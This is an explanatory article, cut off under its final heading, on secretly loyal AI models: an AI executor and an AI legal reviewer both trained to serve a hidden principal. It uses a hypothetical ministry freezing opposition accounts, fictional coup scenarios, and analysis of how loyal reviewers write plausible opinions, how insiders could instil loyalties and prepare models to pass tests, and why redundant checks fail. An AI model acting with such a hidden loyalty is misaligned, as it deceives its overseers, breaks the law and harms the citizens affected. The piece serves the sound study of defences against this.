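# Secret loyalties implanted in both an AI executor and its AI legal reviewer

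## What are an AI executor, an AI legal reviewer and a secret loyalty?

An AI executor is an AI system that carries out the orders of an institution, such as a ministry, an army or a company. An AI legal reviewer is a second AI system that judges whether those orders, or the actions the executor plans in response, are lawful. It can approve them, block them or refer them to a human. The pair is meant to stop people in office from using obedient AI systems to break the law.

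In a hypothetical case, an interior ministry runs its daily business through an AI executor, which drafts decisions, files them with other agencies and sends instructions to banks and police systems. Unknown to the rest of the ministry, someone has trained both the executor and its AI legal reviewer to favour the deputy minister. A month before an election, the deputy minister orders the executor to freeze the main opposition party's accounts on suspicion of money laundering, without evidence. The executor prepares the freeze and passes it to the reviewer, as the ministry's rules require. The reviewer finds the order lawful in a two-page opinion, and the banks comply. Anyone who opens the file later will find an order, a legal opinion and a complete log.

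Each model in this case has a secret loyalty, a deliberately instilled and undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. The deputy minister, whose interests the models advance, is the hidden principal. The controller is whoever can alter both models, either the deputy minister or someone acting for him. Researchers have studied secret loyalties in single models, but no published experiment appears to have tested such a pair. Most claims about two models together are therefore inferences from the single-model research and from arguments about how institutions behave.

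### Why it matters that officials can refuse

An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and each of them can refuse. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues make this point in the law review article *Law-Following AI* (2025), adding that workers outside government can also resist, which makes a coup less profitable. They argue that dependence on "a diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" protects a country against tyranny. Obedient AI agents, which they define as AI systems that do computer-based work as competently as a human expert, would in their view weaken that protection.

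Under American law, soldiers have a duty to disobey certain unlawful orders, even from the president, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though its extent is unclear. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders Seal Team Six, a unit of naval commandos, to assassinate a political rival. Even if the president were immune from prosecution, the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, and the threat of being prosecuted themselves would give them a reason to do so.

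Plenty of officials have carried out unlawful orders, but a leader who relies on people has to guess which of them will refuse, leak or later testify, and guessing gets harder as the plan needs more people. An AI executor removes much of that uncertainty. No court can imprison it, and O'Keefe and colleagues observe that an AI agent without selfish incentives is less likely to betray the people it works for in exchange for a plea bargain. An erasable memory would also leave investigators with less evidence. A small group could then attempt an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of power that relies on AI systems in place of human cooperation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* treats secretly loyal systems as one route to such a coup.

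Lawsuits do little to fill the gap. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a note from the prison doctor so that the pharmacy withholds a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute. If an AI agent forged the note instead, he could not sue it, because the statute applies only to a "person". The pharmacy staff acted on a forged note, and the state in this example has immunity, so he would have nobody to sue. More than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss the article, and they disagreed about how well liability would restrain private companies that use AI agents. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, few of them disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

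### Law-following AI and AI henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build law-following AIs, which are AI agents designed to refuse illegal actions even when the party they serve orders them. Such an agent must also refuse to use illegal means to a lawful end. If a ministry told it to find out who leaked a memo, it would investigate but would not break into journalists' email accounts.

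They contrast this with the "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to the party it serves and breaks the law whenever doing so benefits that party on balance. O'Keefe and colleagues compare a good henchman's caution to that of a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would put the whole cargo at risk. They also draw on the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only so far as it lets him predict what will happen to him. A henchman could therefore pass many ordinary tests of lawfulness, because in most situations obeying the law is also the safest course for the party it serves. It would break the law only where the gain is large and the chance of getting caught is small.

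One of the article's fictional scenarios, set in 2032, shows such a situation. A president in a hard re-election fight uses an AI adviser to send a secret order to a team of military AI agents that specialise in cyber operations. The agents look up the rival candidate's travel plans, take control of the candidate's self-driving campaign bus on a bridge in Michigan and steer it over the edge. They imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide their part. No human officer is involved between the order and the deaths.

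O'Keefe and colleagues care most that AI agents obey core constitutional and criminal law. They do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they would let an agent run some legal risk where the law is uncertain. They think the case for requiring obedience is strongest for agents that exercise government power. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that the US Congress could make funding conditional on a government body showing, before it deploys AI agents, that they follow the law according to a specified evaluation.

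O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also acknowledge that developers have no method that guarantees an agent will keep to a given set of constraints. One of the open problems they list, which bears directly on the ministry case, is how to be sure that a system has no backdoor that lets a user override its law-following constraints by typing a secret phrase.

### Why put the legal judgement in a second model?

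The 2025 article describes a law-following agent as judging its own conduct, but there are reasons to give that job to a separate reviewer. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how anyone could tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to apply the law or merely rationalising what it was going to do anyway. Developers train an executor to complete tasks, which may bias it towards readings of the law that allow the task to go ahead. A separate reviewer has no task to complete, and it produces an opinion that other people can read and contest. Separate review also fits how constitutions already work, since they restrain governments partly by requiring several independent bodies to agree.

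The main reasons to use an AI legal reviewer instead of a human lawyer are cost and speed. O'Keefe and colleagues write that if an agent had to consult a human lawyer about every legal question, it would lose much of its efficiency, and fewer organisations would want one. They expect that specialist "AI lawyers" could advise other agents at machine speed. O'Keefe's 2022 sequence of posts, *Law-Following AI*, sketched a similar arrangement in which an agent that is unsure about the law consults a legal expert system he calls the "Counselor".

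The idea of using one AI system to check that another obeys the law dates back to at least 2016. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed "AI Guardians", oversight systems that check whether a working AI system, such as a self-driving car, obeys the law and human values. The article already had a section headed "Who Will Guard the AI Guardians?" UW CSE's *We need "AI guardians" that adhere to human law and values* (2016), a notice from Oren Etzioni's university department, quotes their comparison of these systems to workers' supervisors and businesses' accountants. *Keeping AI Legal*, also by Etzioni and Etzioni, explains that human inspectors cannot manage alone because AI programs make numerous decisions by themselves, are hard to see into and may change often.

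The ministry example pairs an executor that carries out an institution's orders with a reviewer that rules on each order and can stop it. This design is built from ideas in these works, but none of them proposes exactly this pair. O'Keefe and colleagues place the legal restraint inside the agent that acts and treat AI lawyers as its advisers. The Etzionis propose overseers for AI systems in general.

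Anyone who builds the pair has to decide what information the reviewer gets. It needs at least the text of the order and access to the law. It would do better with the executor's plan, the evidence behind the order and the name of the person who gave it, but most of that is likely to come through the executor. In the example of the forged doctor's note, even a reviewer with no loyalty to the warden would approve the instruction to the pharmacy if it received only that instruction and the note, because it would see a medical decision by a doctor. To catch the forgery, it would need its own access to the medical records or a way to ask the doctor.

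Someone also has to decide what the reviewer treats as the law. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict what a court would decide. They see two problems with this approach, which are that many rules that bind a government are unlikely ever to reach a court, and that the agent must not factor a bribed judge or a promised pardon into its prediction. They also ask whether an AI agent in the executive branch could refuse to follow the president's official interpretation of a statute. If it could not, a leader could openly shape the reviewer's verdicts by issuing interpretations.

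Even an honest reviewer needs to be good at law. O'Keefe and colleagues report that on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, while the models tested recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Those figures are old, and the workshop proceedings put GPT-5 almost twenty percentage points above GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark. They also report that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025. But judging a disputed order when many of the facts are missing is still much harder than answering an exam question.

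The reviewer's powers matter as much as its skill. If it can only advise, it writes an opinion, and the executor or an official decides whether to follow it. If it can block, the payment system or the police database accepts no instruction without its approval. A blocking reviewer gives more protection when it is right, but its mistakes do more damage, because a wrongful refusal could delay an evacuation or a pension payment. Designers would probably let the reviewer send doubtful cases to a human lawyer, and they would have to give somebody the power to overrule it. If the deputy minister had that power, a block would in effect be advice he could ignore, though there would be a record that he had ignored it.

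### What a secret loyalty is

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) gives the fullest account of secret loyalties. Its abstract describes a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests, while its operators, auditors and users have not been told of the loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a shorter summary by Kwon and colleagues, adds that someone must have intentionally caused the model to behave this way. The stricter definition is better because it separates attacks from accidents. The beneficiary might be a state, a corporation, an executive at an AI company or anyone else with the means and motive to compromise a model.

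Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations that activate the loyalty. Action space breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do once the loyalty is active.

A secret loyalty can be very narrow in both what triggers it and what it makes the model do. For example, a model asked to write code inserts one particular security flaw when the request contains a certain password, and otherwise works normally. A legal reviewer with a similarly narrow loyalty would answer "lawful" to any order carrying a certain file number.

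In the broadest form of secret loyalty, the model checks every interaction for a chance to help the hidden principal and picks whatever action would help most. An AI executor in a ministry might delay a rival's licence application, skew the figures in a budget briefing, and do nothing in a week when auditors are visiting. According to Kwon's post *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, such a model has to represent who the hidden principal is and what that person wants, recognise an opportunity, judge the risk of detection and choose an action that suits the moment.

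Researchers have deliberately trained narrow secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, as in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) by Lamerton and Roger. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether current methods can produce broad ones, so the scheming executor described in the last paragraph remains hypothetical.

A loyalty can also be narrow on one dimension and broad on the other. For example, a password may switch it on, after which the model uses its own judgement about how to serve the hidden principal. This distinction matters because the executor and the reviewer have such different jobs. An executor helping to run a seizure of power would need a wide range of actions to deal with situations that no attacker could list in advance. The reviewer has only a handful of possible verdicts, and the deputy minister needs it only to approve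 his orders and write a plausible opinion each time, which is a much narrower behaviour to instil. This comparison is inferred from the two job descriptions, and nobody seems to have measured it. Writing about monitoring systems in general, Kwon and colleagues warn that an attacker with access to the training pipeline could compromise the monitor as well as the model it watches.

### Backdoors, open loyalty and accidents

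A backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In the standard case, the attacker uses training to fix both the trigger string and the output it produces. With a broad secret loyalty, the attacker supplies a goal and the model works out which actions would serve it. A defender who finds the trigger of a standard backdoor can type it in and observe the hidden behaviour. If the trigger activates a loyalty, the defender learns when the model will act on that loyalty, but not everything it would then do. If the loyalty has no fixed trigger, there is no string to find.

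Backdoors and secret loyalties overlap when the loyalty is narrow. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs*, a post that builds on the work of Lamerton and Roger, says the two-dimensional scheme covers both backdoors and narrow loyalties. The reviewer that approves anything with the right file number has a backdoor by any definition. It also has a secret loyalty if the file number exists to serve the deputy minister. A backdoor that made the same reviewer write gibberish would serve no one in particular, so it wouldn't be useful to call it a loyalty.

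An open loyalty is easier to distinguish from a secret one. Suppose the ministry announced that its executor would obey all the deputy minister's orders, lawful or not. The executor would be an AI henchman, but parliament, the press and the courts could respond because they would know about it. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a developer documents, but that secret loyalties need technical defences because their makers design them to escape such oversight. The deputy minister's actual case is less clear because he has real authority over the executor, so most of its obedience to him is proper and would attract no attention. Only its willingness to obey his unlawful orders is secret.

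Accidental misalignment is the hardest to tell apart from a secret loyalty from the outside. Training can give an AI system goals that nobody intended. Such goals usually favour no particular person, and Kwon and colleagues see this difference as an advantage for defenders against secret loyalties, who can at least list the people and organisations that stand to gain. But an accidental goal can also favour someone. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was an unintended result of information the model had about its own origin.

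If xAI's explanation is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty in the strict sense, but its answers would have looked much the same to a user if it had. The model's outputs alone cannot show what its trainers intended, so an investigator would also need the training records. In the ministry's case, the controller may be the person who keeps those records.

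## Why does legal review fail when both models serve the same hidden principal?

The ministry's two models protect people only if each judges an unlawful order independently. If both serve the deputy minister, the reviewer will approve his unlawful order and the executor will carry it out. Four cases with the same order, differing only in which models are loyal to him, help show what each model contributes. These cases are thought experiments, not experimental results.

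Suppose the opposition party has gone to court over its frozen accounts and won. The judge found no evidence of money laundering, and the banks will release the money the next morning unless the ministry sends a new instruction. That evening the deputy minister orders the executor to freeze the accounts again until after the election. He makes up a story about planned riots and claims that this emergency lets the ministry set the ruling aside. A statute allows the ministry to take "necessary" financial measures in an emergency, but no law allows it to ignore a court. The banks accept a freeze only with the reviewer's approval.

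### One order, four cases

If both models are sound, the executor should refuse to draft the instruction, because a court has just ruled on these accounts and the order comes without evidence. If it drafts the instruction anyway, by mistake or because its developers told it to leave legal questions to the reviewer, the reviewer can look up the ruling, ask for the intelligence about the riots and block the freeze when none arrives. The deputy minister could still call the banks himself, or overrule the reviewer if the ministry has given him that power. But he would then need people to cooperate, and they may learn that the ministry's own systems refused.

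If only the executor is loyal to him, it drafts the freeze and prepares the file. It might leave out the ruling, describe the order as a routine renewal and attach a threat assessment that it wrote itself. The reviewer can still stop the order if it has its own source of facts, such as direct access to court records, where it would find the ruling. If it reads only the file, it may approve the freeze, as in the example of the forged doctor's note. The executor might also avoid review, for example by asking the banks for a "technical delay" that the ministry's rules do not count as a freeze.

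If only the reviewer is loyal to the hidden principal, the executor receives the order first and can refuse it. But an executor that leaves legal questions to the reviewer will prepare an honest file that includes the ruling, and the reviewer will approve the freeze anyway. The order then goes through even though only one of the two models is compromised. The file is some help afterwards, because anyone who opens it will find the ruling next to the reviewer's opinion explaining it away.

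If both models are loyal to the deputy minister, the executor chooses the facts and the reviewer writes an opinion to fit them, so a person checking one against the other finds no disagreement. Referral to a human lawyer fails too, because the reviewer decides which cases are doubtful enough to refer and will treat this one as clear. Only people outside the pair can still stop the freeze, such as a bank officer who has read about the ruling in the newspaper or a minister who happens to ask. The party's lawyers will notice the next morning that the money has not arrived, and the court can order its release again. By then the party has lost days of its campaign, and the deputy minister can claim another emergency.

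If the executor relies on the reviewer to judge whether orders are legal, the deputy minister needs only a loyal reviewer to get this order through. A loyal executor would still be useful to him, since it can falsify the file and act without an explicit order.

### Would a sound executor refuse an order that the reviewer has approved?

The reviewer's approval would not excuse a human agent who broke the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al.) notes that under American agency law, agents have to obey only lawful instructions and are personally liable if they break the law, even when following orders. The paper argues that AI agents should have a similar independent duty. An executor built this way would refuse the second freeze whatever the reviewer concluded.

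But the same article gives designers reasons to make the executor defer to the reviewer. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to consult human or AI lawyers in hard cases, which is of little use if the advice never changes what the agent does. They also worry that an agent interpreting the law on its own might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them, which could threaten the stability of the legal order. An executor allowed to take some legal risk also has to estimate that risk, and a specialist reviewer's approval is evidence that it is low.

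A small calculation shows how much difference that evidence could make. Suppose a sound executor thinks there is a 40% chance that an order is unlawful, and its rules let it act only when the chance is below 10%. It believes that the reviewer approves 95% of lawful orders and 5% of unlawful ones. After an approval, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the order is unlawful as

(0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.95) ≈ 3.4%,

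so the executor goes ahead. If the order had looked plainly unlawful, with a 95% chance, the same approval would have brought the figure down only to 50%, and the executor would still have refused.

The numbers are invented, and a language model may not weigh evidence this way, but the calculation suggests that sensible deference protects much better against blatantly unlawful orders than against orders of doubtful legality. The executor's mistake is the 5% figure. A reviewer loyal to the deputy minister approves all his orders, so its approval is no evidence that they are lawful. The executor cannot know this.

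Designers could give the executor its own veto, or a narrower instruction to refuse plainly unlawful orders even after the reviewer approves them. A full veto would block more lawful orders. If each model wrongly refuses 5% of lawful orders, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two together refuse almost 10%. A ministry that tires of these refusals will be tempted to remove the executor's veto, and then anyone who wants to misuse the pair needs to corrupt only the reviewer.

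### How legal doubt helps the hidden principal

The deputy minister does better with an order that an honest lawyer would have to think about than with one that says "disobey the court", because the reviewer can approve the arguable order without misstating any law. Its opinion might argue that the judge ruled on the evidence of money laundering, while the new freeze rests on public order, so the ministry is not disobeying the ruling. The order is weaker on the facts, because it depends on whether anyone is planning riots and why the emergency measure has to fall on the opposition's accounts the night before the accounts are due to be released, but a reviewer loyal to the deputy minister can take his word on both.

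*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, lists how an AI should decide what is lawful as an open problem. The AI could use its own judgement, but the paper notes that the law is sometimes indeterminate as well as hard to discern. When the law is indeterminate, a biased reviewer can't be caught giving the wrong answer because there is no single right one.

The reviewer's other main option is to predict what a court would decide. Although this looks safer here because a judge ruled on these accounts the same day, the reviewer can still predict how a higher court would treat the emergency, on which no judge has ruled and perhaps none will before the election. The article compares such predictions to an "Erie guess", in which an American federal court estimates how a state's highest court would decide a point of state law. The article's rule against counting on a bribed judge excludes only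 bad reasons, so it would not stop a secretly loyal reviewer from giving good reasons for a conclusion that its training had already fixed.

A loyal reviewer can also choose how to interpret the law. Participants at the Cambridge workshop asked whether a law-following AI should be a textualist, who goes by a law's wording, or a purposivist, who goes by its aim. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an AI that follows the letter of the law may satisfy the wording but defeat the aim, while one that follows the spirit has to make moral and social judgements, which are as open to dispute as the values that law-following AI was meant to avoid. A loyal reviewer could switch between the two to suit the deputy minister. It might read "necessary" literally and generously tonight, then treat a strict deadline that is in his way as a guideline next week.

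Vague standards also give a disloyal reviewer room to favor its hidden principal. The workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues discuss the rule of proportionality in the law of war, which depends on the "military advantage" of an attack. By one account, that advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract. Emergency powers often require a similar weighing of harm against need. The reviewer can bias each of these judgments slightly without making an error that anyone could point to.

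Each legal opinion may be defensible on its own, and the bias appears only across many of them. Suppose honest lawyers would approve about half of the orders in some doubtful class. An honest reviewer would then approve five in a row about one time in 32 by chance, so five straight approvals in the month before an election would look suspicious but would be weak evidence of a secret loyalty.

O'Keefe and colleagues raise a related worry about honest judges. If a single district judge could change how every law-following agent reads a law, one person's unusual legal philosophy would affect all of them at once. *Law-Following AI* suggests that randomly chosen panels of judges might rule on such disputes instead. A reviewer that serves a whole ministry concentrates interpretation in much the same way, and the person who secretly trained it can shape its interpretations without having to persuade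 a judge.

### How the opinion reassures officials

The reviewer's opinion also affects the people who read it. On the night of the second freeze, for example, the duty officer at one of the banks has seen the ruling on the news. If the ministry had sent a bare instruction, she would probably have called the bank's lawyers. But it has sent a reasoned legal opinion that covers the question she would have asked them. If the freeze later turns out to be unlawful, she can explain that she relied on the opinion.

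This weakens a long-standing reason for officials to refuse, the fear of prosecution. Officials know that prosecutors are less inclined to charge someone who followed written legal advice in good faith.

She would also find it hard to tell a sound legal opinion from one written to serve the hidden principal. According to the workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues, judging the relative quality of legal briefs and memos is inherently subjective, even where people agree on broad criteria. The proceedings also report that people see legal AI systems as more helpful and trustworthy when the systems use empathetic language. That finding is about users seeking legal help, and a bank officer may be less easily swayed. But a language model can easily sound confident whether or not it has the law right.

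Hernandez Delgado calls it "performative compliance" when AI agents appear to follow the law under evaluation but behave differently once oversight weakens. She fears that law-following AI could become a way of managing liability that rewards the appearance of lawful behaviour. She is mainly concerned with models that pick up this habit in training without anyone intending it, whereas in the ministry the controller would have produced it on purpose.

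For these reasons, a ministry whose AI reviewer is secretly loyal to someone else may be worse off than one with no AI reviewer. This is an inference, and it depends on how much officials trust the reviewer's opinions. They would soon stop reading those opinions if it approved everything, so the controller has good reason to leave it strict about everyone else. If it blocks a careless contract in March and an illegal search in April, officials will be more likely to trust it when the deputy minister needs its approval in May.

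### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Engineers who design nuclear plants call one part of this problem a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail through one shared cause. A plant may have two cooling pumps so that one can take over from the other, but a flood in the room that houses both will disable both. Rausand and Lundteigen's teaching slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that these failures matter because they can undo the benefit of having a spare.

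The simplest way to calculate the risk is the beta-factor model. A handbook from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, splits the total chance Q that a component fails into two parts. One part, (1 − β)Q, comes from causes that affect that component alone. The other part, βQ, comes from causes that disable the whole group together. β is therefore the share of the risk that the components have in common. For a pair, the chance that both fail is roughly

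βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

Suppose each of the ministry's models has a 2% chance of carrying a secret loyalty. If the two risks are independent, β is zero and the chance that both models are disloyal is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Now suppose half of each model's risk comes from a shared cause, such as one person who can retrain both. There is a 1% chance that the shared cause makes both models disloyal, and the remaining 1% risks, which are independent, add a 0.01% chance (0.01 × 0.01). The total is about 1.01%, roughly 25 times the chance under independence.

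| Share of each model's 2% risk that is common | Chance that both models are compromised | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% | the same |
| 10% | 0.23% | about 6 times |
| 50% | 1.01% | about 25 times |
| 100% | 2% | 50 times |

Almost all of the 1.01% comes from the shared cause, so the ministry should focus on reducing that. Halving the shared risk would roughly halve the chance that both models are compromised, while halving the separate risks, for instance by guarding each model's own files better, would lower it only from 1.01% to just over 1.00%.

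More reviewers would not help much either. Three independent models with a 2% risk each would all be compromised in 0.0008% of cases, but if the shared cause reaches all three, the figure stays at about 1%. This estimate may overstate the risk for three models, because it assumes that a shared cause always compromises the whole group. The assumption is harmless for a pair, since a cause that affects only one of two models isn't shared.

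If investigators find that the executor is loyal to the deputy minister, they should also reconsider whether the reviewer is loyal to him. The chance would still be 2% if the two risks were independent, but it is about 50% if half the risk is common to both models. The NRC reasons in a similar way about reactors. After finding a deficiency in one component, its analysts also adjust the chance of a common-cause failure if the deficiency could have affected the redundant components. A ministry that found a disloyal executor would therefore be making a mistake if it kept relying on the reviewer's old opinions.

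These percentages are illustrations, and nobody has the data to replace them. The NRC's own plant models use a more detailed method, with factors drawn from counts of real failures, but the agency sees a use for the beta-factor model where such data are limited or missing. No comparable record of secret loyalties exists, and one would be hard to build because routine tests can expose a faulty pump but may miss a disloyal model for years.

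The biggest omission is the deliberate attacker. Unlike a flood that happens to reach both pumps, he looks for a person, file or process that reaches both models. If the executor can veto orders by itself, corrupting only one model gains him little, so he has reason to corrupt both or give up. Among real attempts, the shared part of the risk could then be nearly all of it, as in the bottom row of the table. If the ministry closes one shared route, he'll look for another, and he'll try harder before an election than after it. Multiplying two small percentages is therefore a poor way to estimate the risk he poses.

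A second model could still reduce the number of attacks, even though it would do nothing to stop a plotter who had compromised both models. Some plotters may be able to compromise only one, and others may not try if they have to compromise both. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats the 2% as fixed.

The 0.04% also includes cases where the executor is loyal to the deputy minister and the reviewer to someone else, perhaps a foreign state. That reviewer might well block his freeze. The chance that two independent compromises favour the same person is therefore lower than 0.04%, so the shared risk is more than 25 times the independent one.

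### How this differs from bribing a supervisor

Economists have also modelled supervisors who side with the people they supervise. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; 1986 journal article) describes an organisation in which an owner hires a worker, and a supervisor watches the worker and reports to the owner. In the ministry, the institution is the owner, the executor is the worker and the reviewer is the supervisor.

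Tirole illustrates the model with a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. The owner sees that the parts have arrived but cannot check their quality. If he can see every payment among the three, he can easily solve this by paying the engineer a fixed salary, so that the engineer gains nothing by lying, and basing the worker's pay on the engineer's reports.

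Now suppose the worker and the engineer can reward each other in secret. The owner wants to pay less when there are more faults, so the other two can share the money gained from a low count. The engineer will therefore always report as few faults as possible. This makes his reports worthless, and a sensible owner would not hire him. Tirole calls this result extreme. If the owner can observe something else that varies with quality, he can tie the engineer's pay to it, and the engineer may be worth hiring.

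The secret rewards are rarely cash. In Tirole's examples, workers spare their foreman a strike, and defence contractors give jobs to the officials they dealt with. Because no court will enforce such a deal, the two sides usually depend on a long relationship where each can punish the other for cheating. Many of the remedies aim to weaken that relationship, such as rotating supervisors, bringing in outside consultants or forbidding payments between the levels.

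Later work also treats collusion as a bargain. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a deal in which the worker pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. The economist Leonardo Felli studies how an organisation can delegate decisions so that one party to a secret deal gains by abandoning it and using what it learned in the negotiation. All these remedies depend on something of value changing hands, or on one side having made a promise it could break.

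The ministry's two models have no such deal. Each favours the deputy minister because someone trained it to, and would do so even if the other did not exist. They don't need to exchange messages either, because the order names the deputy minister and the accounts of his rivals, which is enough for either model to recognise what he wants.

A reward for reporting violations is therefore much less effective. A bonus can tempt the engineer because it may exceed the worker's bribe, but the reviewer isn't taking a bribe. The rewards developers use in training work differently because they change the model itself. More training on correctly judged orders might weaken the reviewer's loyalty, especially if it included orders like the deputy minister's, but the controller may be the person running that training.

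Cutting communication between the models is still worth doing because it stops a compromised executor from persuading an uncompromised reviewer, but it does not help when both models already serve the same principal. The ministry could also remove names from the file, which might keep a loyalty tied to the deputy minister's name from activating. But the reviewer cannot judge whether the emergency is a pretext without knowing whose accounts the ministry wants to freeze.

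Some of Tirole's other advice still applies here because it does not depend on breaking a bargain. He recommends that the owner check some things directly or through independent auditors, though he warns that a special police corps to watch the police does not solve everything. For the ministry, the equivalent would be to get information that passes through neither model, such as a weekly list from the banks of every account they currently have frozen.

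He also explains why organisations that cannot trust their supervisors come to rely on impersonal rules. A factory may forbid a foreman to excuse any absence, even when he knows the worker has a good reason, because a rule without exceptions is easy to enforce. The banks could likewise refuse to freeze accounts that a court has released unless a judge signs the new order. Neither model's loyalty would then affect whether the banks carried out the deputy minister's order. But the rule would delay a freeze in a real emergency until a judge signed it, and the deputy minister would look for an order that the rule did not cover.

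## Who could be in a position to corrupt both models?

A deputy minister can give orders, but he probably cannot train an AI model. To make the executor and the reviewer loyal to him, he needs someone who can change both, such as an engineer at the company that built them or a contractor who adapts them for the ministry. An engineer or contractor with that access could also make the models loyal to himself, or to a foreign government that pays him, without the deputy minister's involvement.

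In a 2025 report from the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Their argument concerns future AI systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. They discuss AI in governments and armies generally, so applying their argument to an executor and a legal reviewer is an inference.

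### Forethought's three risk factors

Forethought's report names three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. Singular loyalty means an institution's AI systems openly obey one leader. A head of state could ask for this without deceiving anyone, because he is often already the formal head of the armed forces. A war or pandemic would give him a reason to hurry. Secret loyalties could let someone outside the chain of command take control, most likely an executive at a leading AI developer. Exclusive access means a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. Forethought expects this because rising training costs may leave only a few developers, and the people who run them can keep the best systems to themselves, citing security or productivity.

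Each factor makes the others worse. A chief executive whose AI workforce obeys only him can tell it to build secret loyalties into the next models. If his AI is better than the auditors' AI, the auditors may not find those loyalties. The secretly loyal models add to his lead, since they can do their best work for him, underperform for other people and give his opponents bad advice.

Forethought illustrates this with a fictional scenario. In 2030 the US government merges the country's most advanced AI development into one project and appoints a Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation of AI passes the loyalty to the next. Outside testers don't detect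 the loyalty because the project is far ahead of them. Soon the army's drones, tanks and communication networks are all loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

If the same project had also built an executor and a legal reviewer, both would have inherited the loyalty, even though Reeves never considered legal review. The report says this could happen if many systems descend from one secretly loyal model, or if the same secretly loyal AI researchers design them separately. In the first case, an investigator could at least see that the executor and the reviewer had a common ancestor, but separately designed models might look unrelated.

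The scenario assumes a great deal, including fully automated AI research, a loyalty that survives every handover, and no rival project able to check the work. Some of the other people who might corrupt both models could do so under less demanding conditions.

### Executives and training staff at the developer

If one company makes both models, its staff have access to both before the ministry sees either. The later stages of training, known as post-training, shape a model's behaviour and values. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson said that the people who run these stages would be best placed to instil a secret loyalty, while other staff test the model for goals it should not have. "The ideal coalition would include both," he said. He added that the people instilling the loyalty might not need the testers' help if they had access to the testers'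 code, because they could then prepare the model for the tests.

To corrupt both of the ministry's models, the plotters would need to get past the people who train the executor, the people who train the reviewer and the people who test both models. Corrupting the reviewer removes the check on the deputy minister's orders, but not the developer's own tests. At a large company, the training and testing could be split among dozens of people in separate teams, but at a small company or a contractor in a hurry, the same few engineers might do all of it.

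Executives have less technical access than engineers but more power to get it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as cases of concentrated power without accountability. They are also concerned about junior researchers and engineers, who work directly with training data and model weights and attract less attention than an executive who suddenly asks for access.

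An employee who got caught could face prosecution and civil claims, but American law has a gap. Banerjee and Aarne say the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, while prosecutors would probably have to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases. To their knowledge, no court has tested that act against an employee who subverted a model through access he was allowed to have. The law might therefore not clearly cover an engineer who did this for the deputy minister.

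The risk of exposure also lasts for years after training. Davidson pointed out on the AXRP podcast that someone could invent a better test five years after the company trained the model, run it on a stored copy and discover the loyalty. To prevent this, the company would have to control every copy of the model and every record of its training, without knowing what tests its own employees might try. With two models, it would have twice as many copies and records to control.

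Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggested another deterrent. An executive who has just shown that an AI can hide a loyalty from everyone else should worry that it is hiding different goals from him. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have tests that it never trained the model to pass, and it could trust those while weaker tests misled outsiders. He did accept that a coup might require the company to push its models into the army faster than it otherwise would, and that a company worried about hidden goals would hesitate to do that.

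Unlike the deputy minister, an executive who wants the models to be loyal to him holds no office in the ministry, so he cannot give the executor orders himself. He needs either an accomplice there or a loyalty broad enough for the executor to act on its own initiative, and nobody has shown that a loyalty that broad is possible.

### The ministry's own staff and contractors

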